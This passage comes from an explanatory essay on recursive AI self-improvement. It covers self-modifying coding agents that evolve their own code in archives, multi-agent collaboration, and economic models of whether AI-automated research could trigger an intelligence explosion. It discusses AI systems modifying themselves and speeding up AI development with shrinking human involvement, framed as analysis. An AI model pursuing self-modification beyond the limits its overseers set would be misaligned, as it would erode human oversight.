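| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Archive, but always develops the best agent so far | 40% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

Without an archive, one bad change damaged everything that came after it, and the system made almost no progress. Always returning to the best agent solved much of that problem, but the full system did better because lower-scoring agents sometimes led to better ones. A child scored below its parent twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent.

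Extra computing may explain some of the difference, though. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the versions without an archive or without self-modification.

Every agent in a given run used the same language models, so their variety came from the code they inherited and the tests they had failed. In this sense, copies of one model did act as different contributors. Their inventions were modest but useful, such as viewing only part of a file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Some of these also helped other models. When both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks and the first agent solved 19%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score by only about one percentage point.

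Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not retrain the language model or alter the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Each agent also followed a human-written procedure to look for its next improvement.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this last procedure editable too. They ran each version of the system five times on tasks beyond programming. In one task, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score rose from zero to 71%, although the first agent scored zero only because it gave answers in the wrong format. In another task, agents wrote the reward that a simulated robot learned from, and the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Without an archive, the median scores were zero and 0.12. Agents that had evolved on these two tasks were also better at producing improved agents for a third, grading mathematics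 solutions. This is some evidence that their ability to make improvements had itself improved, but *Hyperagents* acknowledges that it does not establish self-accelerating progress. The language models and the tests were still fixed, as was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### Exchange and equal budgets

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent inherits code from its ancestors but learns nothing directly from agents in other lines. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn across lines. When two agents from different lines have attempted the same task, one can study what the other did and change its own code accordingly. The system already has records of both attempts, so the comparison requires no further tests.

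Liu and colleagues gave every version 200 test attempts and started each from an agent that solved 50.8% of a Polyglot sample. The full Mendel system reached 93.2%. Without exchange between lines, it reached 74.6%, a difference of about 11 tasks. An earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants have done well, reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, the gap between the Mendel and Huxley systems was only three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues did few repeat runs, so the smaller gap in particular could be due to luck.

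Comparing final scores between papers would be misleading. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports 78.3% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its first agent already scored 68.3% because it used a newer language model. It gained 10 points, while the older system gained 30. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results from several such systems, which used different models and different samples of tasks.

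The Polyglot result is good evidence that copies with different histories can learn from each other. It does not show that a group beats one agent, because it compared only populations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested this more directly by giving single agents and several kinds of team the same tools and the same limit on how much text they could read and write. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than one agent. The teams used part of their text limit on messages between agents, which left less for the task itself.

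So a group does not generally beat one agent with the same computing budget. It can when the work divides into parts, or when its members have learned different things, as in Cook and colleagues' experiment.

How the agents communicate also matters. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), agents played a game in which they combined items to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which all agents always shared with each other, much as in Derex and Boyd's experiment with people.

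### Several voices in one model

A single copy of a model might also get some of the benefits of a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models trained to reason at length do so partly by simulating a discussion between several people. This research is the basis for Evans and colleagues' claim that reasoning is social even inside one mind.

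Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to similar models without reasoning training. An AI judge searched the written reasoning for conversational behaviour, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. The reasoning models did much more of this, even after adjusting for answer length. They also did more of it on harder problems.

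Kim and colleagues tested whether this behaviour causes better answers by altering a pattern of activity inside a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The pattern tends to accompany expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model solved arithmetic puzzles, which typically involve combining numbers such as 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening other conversational patterns chosen at random helped much less. Accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than when they strengthened unrelated patterns.

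In a second experiment, they first trained small models on worked solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues or as monologues. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to the puzzles. After 40 steps of this training, one model scored about 38% if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. Another scored 40% and 18%, respectively, after 150 steps. A model that had seen neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

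This is fairly strong evidence that a conversational style helps small models with simple puzzles, but weaker evidence that the reasoning has several participants. Strengthening the surprise pattern also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle, which a single careful thinker might also do. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the gain, but that estimate depends on the AI judge having recognised all the relevant habits. The judge was reasonably good at telling speakers apart in transcripts of human debates, where its answers could be compared with the real speakers, but a model's reasoning has no real speakers to compare with. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. In either case, the voices can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

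The network scientist Petter Holme doubts the larger claim that societies of AI agents will become superintelligent because human societies are more intelligent than their members. In his blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he objects that groups also produce collective stupidity. He suggests that the two forces may currently balance. Past collective intelligence would then have produced the knowledge that AI models learn from, but neither people nor agents could get much further. He also distrusts promises of imminent breakthroughs from people with a vested interest in them. (Evans and his co-authors all have Google affiliations, though Holme calls his post friendly chatter and says he greatly admires their work.)

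Holme offers the balance as a possibility, but his evidence for it is thin. For example, he cites the diminishing returns to academic science, which could arise because the remaining problems are harder, even if scientists work together as well as ever. He is more convincing when he argues that we should stop drawing analogies with human society, which he admits to having done himself. This applies to pessimists too, since groups of agents may not share the limits of human groups. No human research group can duplicate a member halfway through a task or return to an earlier version of a colleague after a bad decision.

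## Which outside inputs still limit AI research

The AI copies a developer runs need computers for their experiments and data for training their successors, however well they divide up the work. They may also need people to decide what is worth trying. These inputs come from outside the loop in which AI improves AI. How far the loop can go without more of them depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before.

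### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea production function to AI research, treating algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, as in any field. They also make AI models more capable, and more capable models help with the search. Three elasticities describe these effects:

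- a is the response of new improvements to existing algorithms;
- b is the response of new improvements to AI capability;
- c is the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

With the number of researchers, the computing and the data all fixed, progress accelerates if

a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. Algorithms that are 1% better then raise the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly. They also raise capability by 0.8%, which adds another 0.4%. Improvements now arrive 0.8% faster, but the stock they add to is 1% larger, so percentage growth slows slightly. If b is 1.0 instead, the rate of discovery rises by 0.4% + 1.0 × 0.8% = 1.2%, so percentage growth speeds up. The table shows how long efficiency takes to double in each case if the first doubling takes a year.

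| Doubling | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |

AI contributes to its own improvement in both columns, so evidence that it does so cannot tell us which column we are in.

The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose a training run splits its computing equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computing by 45%, but further improvements can never bring the reduction above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

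### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with data by asking how much one extra point of capability must raise research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year while research effort, including computing for experiments, also tripled. If so, each time efficiency triples, research effort must triple too for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more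 productive.

They estimate the actual gain at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points.

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a document about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it covers the tasks people do, while research also depends on computing. These points suggest that 9% is an overestimate. But other assumptions matter just as much, and some of them tend to make the estimate too low.

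| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| AI has only doubled productivity | 15% | 4% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

All of these alternatives are plausible. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and one published estimate that counts every stage of development puts algorithmic efficiency growth at tenfold a year. The last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the gain needed per point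 is higher than 15%. So I put little weight on the conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold, and more on the finding that it is getting stronger.

### The case for software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress could accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. Every gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find the next gain sooner. Progress would accelerate if efficiency grew by more than 1% for each 1% increase in research effort. They compare past software progress with growth in the number of researchers and find that efficiency has probably grown this fast.

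*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of this return to research effort ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Using an average of the underlying estimates, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

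The estimates are very uncertain, and the plausible range for two of the three areas includes values below 1. The average implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, which is odd because extra researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. The most likely explanation is that computing grew at the same time as the number of researchers and caused part of the increase. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and agree that the return would be lower if computing stopped growing. They also give reasons why it might be higher, such as that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the return at 1, which is exactly on the borderline.

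### Human judgement

The software-only argument assumes that AI can do every research task. If people still have to do some of them, their time may become the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the greatest research capacity that a developer could reach even with unlimited computing:

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a lack of work on others.

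If AI can do 90% of the tasks in a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, the researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, which puts ten times as many people on each of those tasks. If σ is close to 0, every task is indispensable, and the laboratory can do at most as much as 10,000 researchers could without AI. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100,000 researchers. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limits rise to 100,000 and 10 million respectively.

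AI research could therefore speed up greatly even if a few tasks still require people. But once a laboratory reaches its limit, adding AI researchers no longer helps, and progress starts to slow again unless the remaining tasks are automated too. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others, which finds that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could prevent this slowdown. They add that we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

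Research taste, or knowing which experiments are worth running, may be less of an obstacle than people often suggest. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, this result is self-reported and covers individual decisions, not the choice of a research programme. Debugging can also be an obstacle. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

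### Computing for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched the best human researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They would all have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this competition for chips among the strongest objections to a software-only explosion.

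The strength of the objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time to think might choose their experiments better, or learn what they need from smaller ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits overall research effort. The table shows how that effort changes if thinking grows 1,000-fold while computing stays fixed, assuming the two count equally at the start.

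| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If firms responded by using far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58.

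But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more computing each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts the near-full-scale experiments a firm could run with its computing, and got an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They show that in that case a software-only explosion would happen only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better, even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

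The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it means that the number of full-scale experiments a firm could run never changed. This makes its estimate of how firms trade experiments against staff hard to trust.

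Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms have let experiments use less compute in the past, so researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. That is true of experiments of a fixed size. But if useful experiments have to be about as large as the latest training run, better algorithms do not help, because the same chips can still run only the same number of them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far AI could extend this.

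### Gains that came with scale

The history of training methods gives another reason to doubt that software can advance alone. By one well-known estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models, one or more at a time, and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and others from the literature added less than another factor of ten.

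Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more on bigger computers. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as their transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The other improvement of this kind was a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text, which gave a factor of 3.7. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of about 3,400-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

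Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may be a few old ideas becoming more valuable as computing power grew. Gundlach and colleagues show how the usual measure can mislead. If a developer trains ever larger models of one unchanging modern design, the design seems to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything. This apparent progress would stop if computing power stopped growing. An idea that only helps at large scale would also look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who rely on small experiments might miss it.

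The factor of 350 is a long extrapolation, since the largest of the transformers had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023, before the main advances in training models to reason. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected computing to keep growing. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small training runs, and an AI system in that position could do the same. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody has shown how much improvement such a search would find.

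### Data, training time and chips

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers. This is true of some AI research, because an agent can often test whether a change makes training faster. Self-improvement might therefore accelerate in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, while abilities that depend on slower feedback from the real world lag behind.

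Researchers disagree about how much data has mattered so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has actually been improvement in data, such as better filtering of training text. The gain from filtering is mostly a one-time gain. They also cite the opposite view, that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

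Training a large model can also take three months or more, and the new model can't speed up research until it starts work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much this delay limits progress. If each gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next model, and a new model arrives every three months, gains can grow at most about fivefold (1.5⁴) in a year. Hiring or copying more researchers cannot raise that limit. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear by how much.

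New chips would relieve several of these limits at once. The world's stock of computing power for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models help to fund this growth by bringing in revenue and investment that developers can spend on hardware. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on factories, power stations and planning decisions. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. A developer whose progress depends on a growing supply of chips may advance very quickly, but it still relies on many other people's work.

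Other laboratories may also be an outside input. In Burtsev's model, an improvement at one laboratory can help a second, whose results later help the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra unit of research ability at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units in its own next model and 0.4 units at its only rival. The two laboratories together can sustain an acceleration, because each unit leads to 1.1 units across both, but neither could do so alone, because 0.7 is below 1. A measurement taken inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry as a whole. A laboratory that kept its results secret and learned nothing from its rivals might stall.

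### What developers report

AI companies now publish some measures of how much research their models do. Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, write that Anthropic also reported a rise in the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using coding agents to train, evaluate and secure its future models.

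These figures are all self-reported, and they measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI surely speeds up some of the rest too, but more code does not mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR tentatively estimated that the company's pace had only doubled.

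Even a doubling of pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. As Burtsev points out, a laboratory can speed up because it has more computing or more staff, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. To tell a self-sustaining loop from ordinary progress, researchers would have to measure how much each new model adds to the productivity of the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues say that developers could help by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. There are almost no public data on how much they spend running agents.

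Direct tests of AI research ability give mixed results. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Developers report that their own models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do badly at complex debugging.

METR also compared the returns from spending money on agents and on people. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If agents generally run out of easy improvements this quickly, spending more on them will not keep the self-improvement loop going. However, the agent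 result comes from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent might get much further before levelling off.
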